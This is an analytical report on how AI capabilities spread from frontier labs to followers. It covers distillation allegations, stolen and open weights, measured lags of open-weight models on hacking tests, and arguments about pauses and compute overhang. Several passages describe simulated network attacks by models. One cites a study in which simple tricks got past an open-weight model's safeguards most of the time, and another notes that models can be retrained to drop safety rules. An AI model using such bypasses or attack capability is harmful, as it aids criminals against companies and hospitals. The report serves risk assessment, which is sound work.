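Followers used to learn what leaders had done mainly from published research. In 2019, OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2, but in 2023 it published almost none of this for GPT-4. According to Pilz, Heim and Brown, the efficiency gains of leading companies now spread mainly through employees who change jobs. Leaks and independent discovery by rivals also contribute.

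Employees who change companies bring useful knowledge with them, even if they take no files. Knowing which of ten promising ideas failed at large scale can save a new employer a lot of computing power. A company that hires nobody still learns from a rival's product that the capability is possible, which is often a good reason to put more people on the problem. DeepSeek appeared to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months.

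Mertens and colleagues tried to separate what the whole field knows from what individual companies know. Progress shared by everyone made training about 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly threefold a year. Shared progress and private know-how contributed about equally to the falling cost of small models. The most efficient company got about 61 times as much out of its computation as the average small developer did. But a company's know-how does not guarantee a good result, since the same company's models could differ in efficiency by a factor of 40.

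Data is harder to copy than a training method. A researcher can describe a method in a paragraph or remember it after changing jobs, but OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for their models. A rival that wants equivalent data has to pay for it or extract it from the finished model.

### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends this "teacher" a large number of questions and trains another model, the "student", on its answers. The answers serve as worked examples of exactly what the developer wants the student to do, so the developer doesn't have to find experts to write them. DistilBERT, an early demonstration that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's ability while using about 3% of the computation, though the teacher had to exist first.

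In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling US AI models on an industrial scale. In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), the agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got around regional bans through a grey market of resellers called "transfer stations", and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

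China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the same week. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, for the Chinese newspaper Global Times, that a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

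The two governments partly agree, since the agencies also call distillation a legitimate and useful technique. The agencies object to the scale, the evasion of restrictions, and the copying of capabilities that American companies had tried to protect.

How much distillation helps followers matters more for proliferation. The agencies call distillation the "core" of the six companies' AI development, but followers in general may not depend on it so heavily. Epoch AI notes that some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find that the computation needed for a given capability falls very fast.

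The advisory does not settle this, because it gives evidence that the companies collected a lot of data but does not estimate how good their models would have been without it. Some of its details are also odd. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, eight months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates would still be wrong.

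The statistical evidence doesn't settle whether distillation is behind most of the fall in training costs either. If it were, one might expect faster progress in a sample that includes distilled models. When Ho and colleagues added known distilled models to their sample, their estimate of progress fell slightly, from 6 times a year to 5. But many developers never disclose whether they used another model's outputs, so the original sample may contain distilled models too.

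Distillation very probably saved these companies time and money, since they went to so much trouble to do it. It is less certain that they would be far behind without it. A better test may come if American companies follow the agencies' advice to detect suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. If the agencies are right, Chinese progress should then slow noticeably.

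The agencies have a good point that a follower's cheap training run can depend on heavy spending by a leader. DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million excludes the cost of acquiring the data and what American companies spent on the models that produced some of that data.

### Stolen and published weights

Someone who has a model's weights doesn't need to train it. Pilz, Heim and Brown name competitors, governments and major terrorist groups as possible thieves of these weights. A government that steals them has reason to keep them to itself, so the theft may add only one new holder. If the thief publishes the weights or sells them carelessly, the result is the same as an open release.

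Open-weight release spreads a capability fastest and to the most people. A terrorist group may never be able to spend $14 million on a training run, but it can get the capability once some company can afford the run and chooses to publish the resulting model. Researchers can measure this delay by comparing open-weight models with frontier models.

The training cost therefore determines when a developer can first publish the model, and the developer then decides whether to do so. If a falls from 6 to 3 because small runs gain less from better algorithms, a lone individual might have to wait several more years to train the model. A well-funded open-weight developer would be delayed much less, and the individual could then download its model.

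### Why the leader usually meets a danger first

Falling costs help the leader as well as the followers. Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish an access effect, which lowers the cost of a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which raises the performance possible on a given budget. Because of the performance effect, followers who reach an old capability are still behind the leader.

Suppose the leader spends $1 billion on a training run, and a follower has $10 million. With a = 6 and h = 1.4, the follower can match the leader's original model after 2.2 years. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that investment in AI hardware has grown 2.5 times a year over the past decade. If the leader's spending has grown at that rate, its newest run costs about $7 billion. Each dollar also buys 100 times as much effective compute as it did at the start, so the newest run uses more than 700 times the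 effective compute of the one the follower has just matched.

The leading AI developer will usually be the first to build a model that can, say, plan a serious cyberattack. Everyone else gets some warning if the developer tests for this ability and tells the government. If it doesn't test, a customer may discover the ability first.

This argument works best for general-purpose models. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation that GPT-3 did. A similar specialised tool for designing pathogens might appear in a university laboratory before any large company has built one and can warn of the danger.

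The leader's advantage also shrinks when performance nears its maximum. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have hardly improved them since. Some dangerous tasks may be similar. Once a model can give a novice all the useful written help for making a known virus, a much better model can't add much, and any follower's model that reaches the same level is equally dangerous for that task.

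How long the lead lasts depends partly on what it consists of. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to computation, but their data end in March 2025, and Kaplan gives algorithms the larger role since then. If Kaplan is right, the leaders' advantage may now be easier to copy than it was, because an employee who joins a rival can bring an algorithm but not a data centre.

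### What slows the spread

Secrecy is the cheapest defence. Leading companies publish much less than they used to, and when METR assessed Anthropic, the company removed evidence that could help other developers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) says that such secrecy could slow followers substantially, but finds that they still catch up eventually if the field shares some progress. By the formula, if followers get only a threefold gain each year instead of sixfold, the $1 billion run takes 3.2 years to fall to $10 million instead of 2.2. The extra year is valuable, but companies would find it hard to keep half of all progress secret, because their staff change jobs and their models answer questions from the public.

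The cost of running a large model is another obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about a terabyte of fast memory, roughly thirty times what a top gaming card has. Reasoning models cost even more to run because they write long chains of thought before answering. But running costs fall too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms alone make open-weight models about 3.2 times cheaper to run each year at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. While running costs are high, it is expensive to run thousands of automated scams around the clock, but someone who needs a week of help with one attack can still rent a server.

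Training a model across thousands of chips is also difficult, and few engineers have the skills to do it. The large differences between models from the same company suggest that even experienced teams often get it wrong. Downloading a model and retraining it to ignore its safety rules takes far less skill. The shortage may not last, since AI is getting better at the engineering that large training runs require.

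Finally, developers who have published their models' weights can stop doing so. Some Chinese companies already keep certain models closed. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, but it kept those of its large Qwen3-Max private in 2025. A company loses more by giving away a model that customers would pay for, so this may become more common as Chinese models improve. Withholding weights would delay the spread of a capability only until another developer reached the same level and decided to publish.

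## How far behind the frontier are the models anyone can download?

The best models that anyone can download are usually three to seven months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The lag depends on the skill and on how researchers measure it. For hacking, the dangerous capability that evaluators have compared most closely, the lag has recently been about four to seven months.

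### Measuring a lag

To measure the lag, researchers give open-weight and closed models the same tests, find the earliest closed model that did at least as well as the open-weight one, and compare the two release dates. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and the model scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's general capabilities index. The first closed model to score at least as high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.5. It was released on 18 November 2025, which puts Kimi K2.6 five months behind.

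The measured lag depends on which model Kimi K2.6 is compared with. It scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro but above GPT-5, which was the leading model when it was released in August 2025. Counting from that release gives a lag of more than eight months. But all the scores are estimates, and Kimi K2.6's could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159. A score at the top of that range would match much newer models.

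Epoch AI gives the open-weight model the benefit of the doubt. It recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results, and treats the open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. It measures the lag this way for every day in a period and takes the average, which was four months from January to late May 2026. The average would be six months if the open-weight model had to have the higher central estimate.

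Epoch AI has published several comparisons of this general kind:

| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models behind the frontier, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Open-weight models behind the frontier, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Chinese models behind US models, general index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
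| Open-weight models behind closed ones, visual and spatial reasoning | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI's general figure for the lag rose from three months to four, but this increase is too small to call a trend because the choice of rule for measuring it alone can add two months.

According to Epoch AI, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023. Over much the same years, Chinese models have been further behind the frontier than open-weight models, probably because some of the best open-weight models were American, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024. By 2026 the leading open-weight models were Chinese, so both gaps now largely measure the same companies.

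The hacking figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses a version of the index made up of cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, which is between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). They warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

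Epoch AI got six to seven months by counting from the release of those closed models to October, when it made the comparison. But Z.ai had launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August, only about four to five months after the closed models. A lag measured to the present keeps growing until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so it will usually be longer than a lag between release dates.

### Seventy tasks and a simulated company

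The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compares release dates. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a vulnerability, attacking a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. Eighteen need some technical background but little knowledge of security. Another 25 need roughly one to three years' experience, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

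The other test was a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

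AISI's headline lag of four to seven months comes from GLM-5.2's results on the two tests. In 2025, AISI's internal tests had put the lag at six to ten months. V4-Pro did worse on the network than GLM-5.2. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking even when new, so V4-Pro's lag there must have been more than seven months. But attackers can choose which model to download, so the lag should be measured with the best one.

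The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On the narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. Someone could run V4-Pro on the network about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. The extra attempts help if the model fails through bad luck, but not if it lacks a necessary skill.

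AISI considers the network result weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks because it has fewer networks to test on. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it can't break into the next machine or because it loses track of a long plan. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI also warned that its results do not show whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April.

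### Kimi K3 finishes the attack once

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI tested it together with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

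Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to do this, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and that GPT-5.5 followed with two of ten. Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview in April, so if a single success is enough, the open-weight lag was only about three months.

The lag was longer for an attacker who needs a model that usually succeeds, for example because the first mistake would set off an alarm. By July, the two best closed models were succeeding in six and seven attempts out of ten. An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed may need only one success. However, one success in ten attempts is very little data, compatible with a true success rate of under 1% or of more than 40%.

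The average step reached is also a rough guide, because the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to the technology news site TechInformed. A model at step 17 has therefore done less than half of the work, even though it has passed more than half of the steps.

Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. The two institutes tested this with ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It measures how far a model gets towards running its own code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, better than GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never managed to run its own code. The best closed models succeeded on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

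Yet Kimi K3 was close to the frontier on popular general tests. The Decoder, a news site, suggests that distillation could explain its weaker hacking results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer who trains a model on Claude's answers gets few examples of advanced hacking. This is plausible, but The Decoder also reports that Kimi K3 was weak in mathematics, which filters on hacking can't explain.

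### A June model's equal by November

Moonshot then trained Kimi K3 further to produce Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it used substantially more computing power for the later stages of training, in which models practise tasks. Moonshot released the model in October 2026 and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares it on three new simulated networks with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

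These networks have better security than the old one. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first, Doing Life, as a small corporate network with antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods disabled. AISI turned off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test but didn't modify Kimi K3.1 Pro, which didn't refuse anything.

Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, gives the results:

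| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts | Succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts |
| A harder version of Doing Life | Succeeded once | Came close |
| Zero Energy | Failed | Failed |

Kimi K3.1 Pro had one more success than Mythos 5 on each of two networks, but with so few attempts, the results could easily have gone the other way. They are still strong evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro is much closer to Mythos 5 than Kimi K3 was to the best models of July. Mythos 5 came out in June, so the lag was about four months to Kimi K3.1 Pro's release and five to the publication of its weights. AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held" since July.

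Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, an attacker would spend about $140 for every success on Doing Life. That is very little for a complete attack on a company. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI says success on them does not necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before it published the weights. Faisal notes that AISI tested the version Moonshot offers over the internet. If that version already had the cuts, it still had plenty of hacking skill. If only the published weights had them, downloaded copies may be somewhat worse at hacking than the tests suggest, at least until someone trains the skill back in.

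Since June, two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have completed Zero Energy. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks open-weight models will probably match the current closed frontier in 2027. This fits the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured. Four to seven months from December 2026 would be April to July 2027. The date when an open-weight model first completes Zero Energy will be a good test of the estimate.

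### Why the true lag may be longer

All these comparisons measure the lag from the date a closed model is released or announced, but companies often use their best models internally for weeks or months before that. If a company had a capability for two months before release, the actual lag was two months longer than the measured one. Epoch AI also leaves out models that have too few public test results, and those may include some of the most capable.

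Open-weight developers may also train more heavily for well-known tests. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models trail closed models by more on private tests than on public ones. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American companies do, because they want to be seen as close behind. But Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, also calls the Chinese models genuinely strong and thinks it would be naive to attribute their success to this focus on benchmarks.

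A single test can be misleading about how far a model lags. GLM-5.3 showed no lag on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and reproduce real vulnerabilities. It scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). But it did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The security firm Irregular later tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed only three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

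Moonshot's own figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro have the same problem. Moonshot reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2%. But in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed Zero Energy and Kimi K3.1 Pro did not.

### Why it may be shorter

Other errors make open-weight models look weaker than they are. A model's performance depends on its instructions, its tools and how long it can work, and AISI did not tune any of these for the open-weight models it tested in July. A determined user can spend months tuning them and can also retrain the model on examples of the task. A test in the week of release measures the model before any of this work.

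The lag can also be the wrong measure for an attacker who can't use closed models without their safeguards. AISI and CAISI switch the safeguards off to measure what a model can do at its best, but criminals have to use the version the company sells.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested this for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never got past Claude's. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, and more skilled attackers may do better. But if the result is roughly right, GLM-5.3 gave many criminals more help with hacking than they could get from any closed model, including the newest. Its release was therefore a large and sudden improvement for them, however far the model was behind the frontier.

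### Different skills have different lags

In CAISI's tests, the gap between GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, depended heavily on the skill tested. On the MMLU-Pro exam, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. MMLU-Pro is a poor way to measure a lag because every model in CAISI's comparison scored between about 85% and 90% on it, so even quite old models look level with newer ones.

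Open-weight models do badly on some unusual tests. Lambert says they were very far behind in April 2026 on tests such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, reports that they lag by about seven months at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Lambert also expects open-weight developers to struggle more in areas such as law, accounting and healthcare, where training data is more private than computer code.

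None of these studies measures how much models help with biological weapons, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results. A government could reasonably use six months as a first guess for the lag in biology.

A model that anyone can download may still be too large to run at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro has around three trillion parameters and would need the memory of about ninety top gaming cards. Renting servers gets around this, but a server company can notice abuse and cut a customer off. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card lagged the frontier by a year or less. That longer lag may be the relevant one for someone who wants to use AI unobserved.

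### The same lag can hide a growing gap

A lag in months measures how long ago the best closed model was as capable as the best open-weight model is now, so the same lag means a larger capability gap when progress is faster. Suppose the best closed model gains 15 points a year on a capability index and the best open-weight model is four months behind, a gap of five points. If the frontier speeds up to 30 points a year and the lag stays at four months, the gap grows to ten points. These rates of progress are close to those METR found for Anthropic's models on a similar index, before and after a speedup.

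The gap between open-weight models and the frontier can widen within weeks. In late October 2026, the top score on Epoch AI's general index was 169, Mantell and Stewart report. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. An open-weight model whose score stayed the same fell another five points behind in less than three weeks. In Epoch AI's figures up to October 2025, a gap of seven points corresponded to a lag of three months.

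The capability gap in hacking may have grown even though the time lag shrank. gentic.news reports that AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for AI's hacking ability from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The midpoints of AISI's ranges for the lag are eight months for 2025 and 5.5 months for mid-2026. An eight-month lead makes frontier models twice as capable as downloadable ones if ability doubles every eight months, while a 5.5-month lead makes them about 2.25 times as capable if it doubles every 4.7 months.

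This helps a bank that can use the newest closed models to defend itself, because its advantage over attackers with open-weight models has grown slightly. It does not help a small hospital that can't get those models or has nobody to run them. The hospital has to fix its known weaknesses before attackers can exploit them with an open-weight model, and it now has about two and a half months less to do so.

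## Does a later arrival put the capability in more hands?

Whether a later arrival puts the capability in more hands depends on what causes the delay. If followers progress by copying the leader, slowing the leader slows them too, and the leader is still alone when it first reaches the capability. If followers do their own research, or a limit on spending holds back the richest company while costs keep falling, several developers may reach the capability at about the same time.

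### Altman's case for arriving early

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 post, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman described four possible futures, in which AGI comes soon or late and takeoff is slow or fast. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest was AGI soon with a slow takeoff. If AGI came soon, developers would find it easier to coordinate, and takeoff would more likely be slow because there would be less of a "compute overhang". He also wrote that a gradual transition gives people time to understand AI and write regulations.

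A compute overhang is unused computing power that would let companies suddenly make AI much more capable. In the LessWrong discussion of *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, a commenter who works on AI chips gives an extreme example. Suppose OpenAI and DeepMind had failed early and investors ignored AI for another twenty years, while the price of computation halved every two to three years. Computation would then be 256 times cheaper, so $7 trillion worth of it would cost $27 billion. Whoever then trained a very large model could go straight to something dangerous, and nobody would have practiced with weaker models.

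Hadshar and Lintz (2023), in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, give the fullest version of Altman's argument, though they don't work for OpenAI and neither is fully convinced. They agree that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be better still, but argue that a long wait makes a slow takeoff less likely. In 2023 there were only a handful of leading companies, all Western, and most took the risks of AI seriously. Later there might be more companies, in more countries, including less cautious ones.

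The argument also holds only if a month during takeoff is worth more than a month beforehand. This is plausible, because during takeoff researchers can test safety methods on powerful models, and governments tend to regulate things that already exist. One commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's post guesses that a pause gains six months now but loses three months during takeoff. On that guess, a pause does harm if the later months are more than twice as valuable. Another commenter thinks that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research, in which case the pause would lose far more than it gained. Both numbers are guesses, and the first assumes that a pause shortens takeoff.

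Altman's two preferences, short timelines and a slow takeoff, conflict when it comes to limiting the number of actors. Hadshar and Lintz concede that a slow takeoff probably involves more developers and more proliferation than one company suddenly leaping ahead. They think short timelines partly make up for this by keeping the current companies in the lead.

### Is there less unused computing power if AGI comes soon?

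One participant in the *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* discussion objected that very short timelines should mean a larger overhang, because companies would still have plenty of room to increase their spending on computing power when AGI arrived. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown. If the same methods had produced AGI in 2023, the largest technology companies could have afforded to spend a hundred times as much on the next model.

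Another participant replied that Altman probably had a halt in mind. If everyone stopped working on AGI for ten years, chips would improve so much that AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The two were talking about different kinds of delay. If AGI takes ten years because it is hard, companies use the new chips as they arrive, whereas during a halt the improvements accumulate unused.

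Altman's plans fit the argument badly. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* points out that someone worried about an overhang should not be trying to build far more chips. Its author later added that OpenAI had secured computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025. The commenter who works on chips replied that new AI chips go straight into clusters, where developers learn from each larger model, so no idle stock builds up.

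That reply applies better to training than to what happens afterwards. A comment on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips but could run a copy on about eight. If AGI had similar requirements, the cluster that trained it could immediately run about 1,250 copies. Building more clusters raises that number and leaves room for larger training runs. Kaplan reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used modest amounts of computation in training, which suggests that there is still room for larger runs.

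A pause doesn't always create an overhang. According to AI Impacts, a limit on training leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or companies evade it, and only if they can then catch up to where they would have been. If a company pauses for a year and can catch up fully, it jumps ahead by a year's progress when the pause ends. If it can only resume at the old rate, it stays a year behind where it would have been. The real outcome is probably somewhere in between, and AI Impacts doubts that history offers a good comparison.

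A paused company looks unlikely to catch up fully, because companies learn by doing. A training run ten times larger than any before it will go better if the company has already done one three times larger. Selling AI also brings in money and data for the next model, and a paused company misses out on some of both. A government could further reduce the risk of a jump by raising its limit gradually instead of letting it expire on a fixed date.

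*Against "argument from overhang risk"* replies more generally that a pause directly gives people more time, while the rebound is a side effect. Side effects can outweigh the main effect, but anyone who claims they do should have to show it. This argument is right for most realistic pauses. It is least reassuring about a long limit on training that a new government repeals overnight.

Altman has since become more open to slowing down. After the July 2026 breakout by OpenAI's models, he said on a podcast that developers may have to pace AI so that society has time to "harden", Axios reported. This doesn't strictly contradict what he wrote in 2023, since slowing down once models are dangerous is one way to get a slow takeoff.

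The overhang argument is mainly about how suddenly AI improves. A jump by one company is frightening, but only that company then has the capability. How many others get it depends on how they progress while the leader waits.

### Illustration 1: followers copy the leader

Suppose the leading company is 24 months from a dangerous capability. Its followers copy its methods and train on its models' answers, and they always match its capabilities six months later. The leader gets the capability in month 24 and the followers get it in month 30.

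Now suppose the leader takes a year longer, so it reaches the capability in month 36 and the followers reach it in month 42. In both cases only one company has the capability at first, and everyone has six months to prepare for its spread. On any date, the delay either reduces the number of holders or leaves it unchanged. In month 33, for example, no company has the capability, whereas all of them would have it without the delay.

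The record in hacking looks somewhat like this. The lag of open-weight models behind the frontier shrank between 2025 and 2026, even though the frontier was speeding up. If followers had been advancing independently at a steady pace, their lag in months should have grown. The shrinking lag is only weak evidence of copying, because followers may have sped up for other reasons, such as better AI tools.

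The number of followers can grow even if their lag behind the leader stays the same. Hadshar and Lintz expect that, over time, stronger commercial incentives and lower barriers to entry could bring in new developers, and that staff may leave the leading companies to start their own. If there are three followers in 2028 and ten in 2030, all six months behind the leader, then a two-year delay means that ten companies rather than three get the capability after the leader has had it alone for six months.

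### Illustration 2: followers do their own research

Now suppose the leader and one follower both start 24 units of progress from the capability. The leader advances one unit a month and arrives in month 24. The follower does all its own research, advances 0.8 units a month and arrives in month 30. The table shows what happens if the leader slows down and the follower doesn't.

| Leader's speed (units a month) | Leader arrives | Follower arrives | Leader's head start |
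|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| 0.9 | Month 26.7 | Month 30 | 3.3 months |
| 0.8 | Month 30 | Month 30 | None |
| 0.7 | Month 34.3 | Month 30 | The follower is 4.3 months ahead |

If the leader slows down by a tenth, it uses up almost half of its head start, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead. The leader can delay the capability by six months at most, because the follower will reach it in month 30 whatever the leader does. Slowing to 0.7 delays the capability no more than slowing to 0.8, and it lets the follower get there first.

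With more followers, the capability also starts out in more hands. If five companies advance at 0.8 units a month and the leader slows to match them, all six companies reach the capability at the same time. Without the slowdown, the leader would have had the capability to itself for six months and could have used that time to find and fix the weaknesses it exposes.

Real followers probably make some progress on their own and some that depends on the leader's. Suppose the follower makes 0.4 units of progress a month on its own and gets another 0.4 units for each unit the leader makes. When the leader slows to 0.9 units a month, the follower slows to 0.76 and arrives in month 31.6. The head start is then 4.9 months, so the leader loses about one month of it instead of 2.7.

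If the leader stops for three months and then quickly makes up the lost progress, it keeps its six-month head start. As AI Impacts notes, whether a company can catch up after a pause determines both whether there is an overhang and whether the pause uses up its lead. A safety advocate therefore can't assume both harms at their worst, because a pause that uses up the leader's whole advantage leaves little room for the leader to make a sudden jump.

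### Illustration 3: the cause of the delay matters

A commenter in the discussion of *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* uses a thought experiment to show that the arrival date alone determines very little. If everyone on Earth hibernated for twenty years, AGI would arrive twenty years later, but takeoff would be no faster because everyone would wake up exactly where they left off. By the same reasoning, the capability would be in no more hands than without the delay. A delay changes who gets the capability only if some activities stop while others continue.

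Suppose a capability would cost $100 billion to train today, and a government forbids anyone to spend more than $1 billion on a training run. The cost has to fall a hundredfold before anyone can legally build it. If the cost falls sixfold a year, the middle estimate for better algorithms alone, that takes log 100 / log 6, or about 2.6 years. Every developer with $1 billion to spend can then build it.

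Algorithmic progress might slow down instead, so that the cost only halves each year. The cost would then take about ten years to fall from $1 billion to $1 million, rather than about four. The table compares both kinds of delay, assuming that someone would pay the $100 billion now if there were no cap.

| Policy or event | First possible arrival | Cost reaches $1 million | Time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
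| No delay | Now | 6.4 years | 6.4 years |
| $1 billion cap | 2.6 years | 6.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Costs only halve each year | Now | 16.6 years | 16.6 years |
| Both | 6.6 years | 16.6 years | 10.0 years |

A small developer with $1 million has to wait 6.4 years for the capability with or without the cap. The cap removes the 2.6 years in which only the richest could have had the capability, which a cautious company or government could have used to prepare. Slower algorithmic progress, by contrast, gives the world ten more years before the cost reaches $1 million. It would also delay the first arrival if nobody could afford $100 billion at the start.

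Having more developers at the start also makes open release more likely. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of publishing its model's weights, the chance that at least one of ten developers does so is 65%. Small groups might then get the capability after 2.6 years, long before they could afford to train a model that has it.

A cap on spending might also slow algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues argue that the value of many important improvements only becomes clear in large training runs. Researchers who can't do large runs would have trouble discovering or using them. If the cap reduced the yearly fall in costs from sixfold to threefold, the first arrival would take 4.2 years instead of 2.6, and the cost would take 10.5 years instead of 6.4 to fall to $1 million. The cap would then protect against small groups as well as large companies.

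A cap would also slow the frontier. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the computation used to train the top model grew almost 5,000-fold, which alone could explain the whole improvement in the top score. They expect frontier progress to slow significantly if computing power stops growing so fast. A cap would probably slow the frontier less now, if Kaplan is right that algorithms play a growing role.

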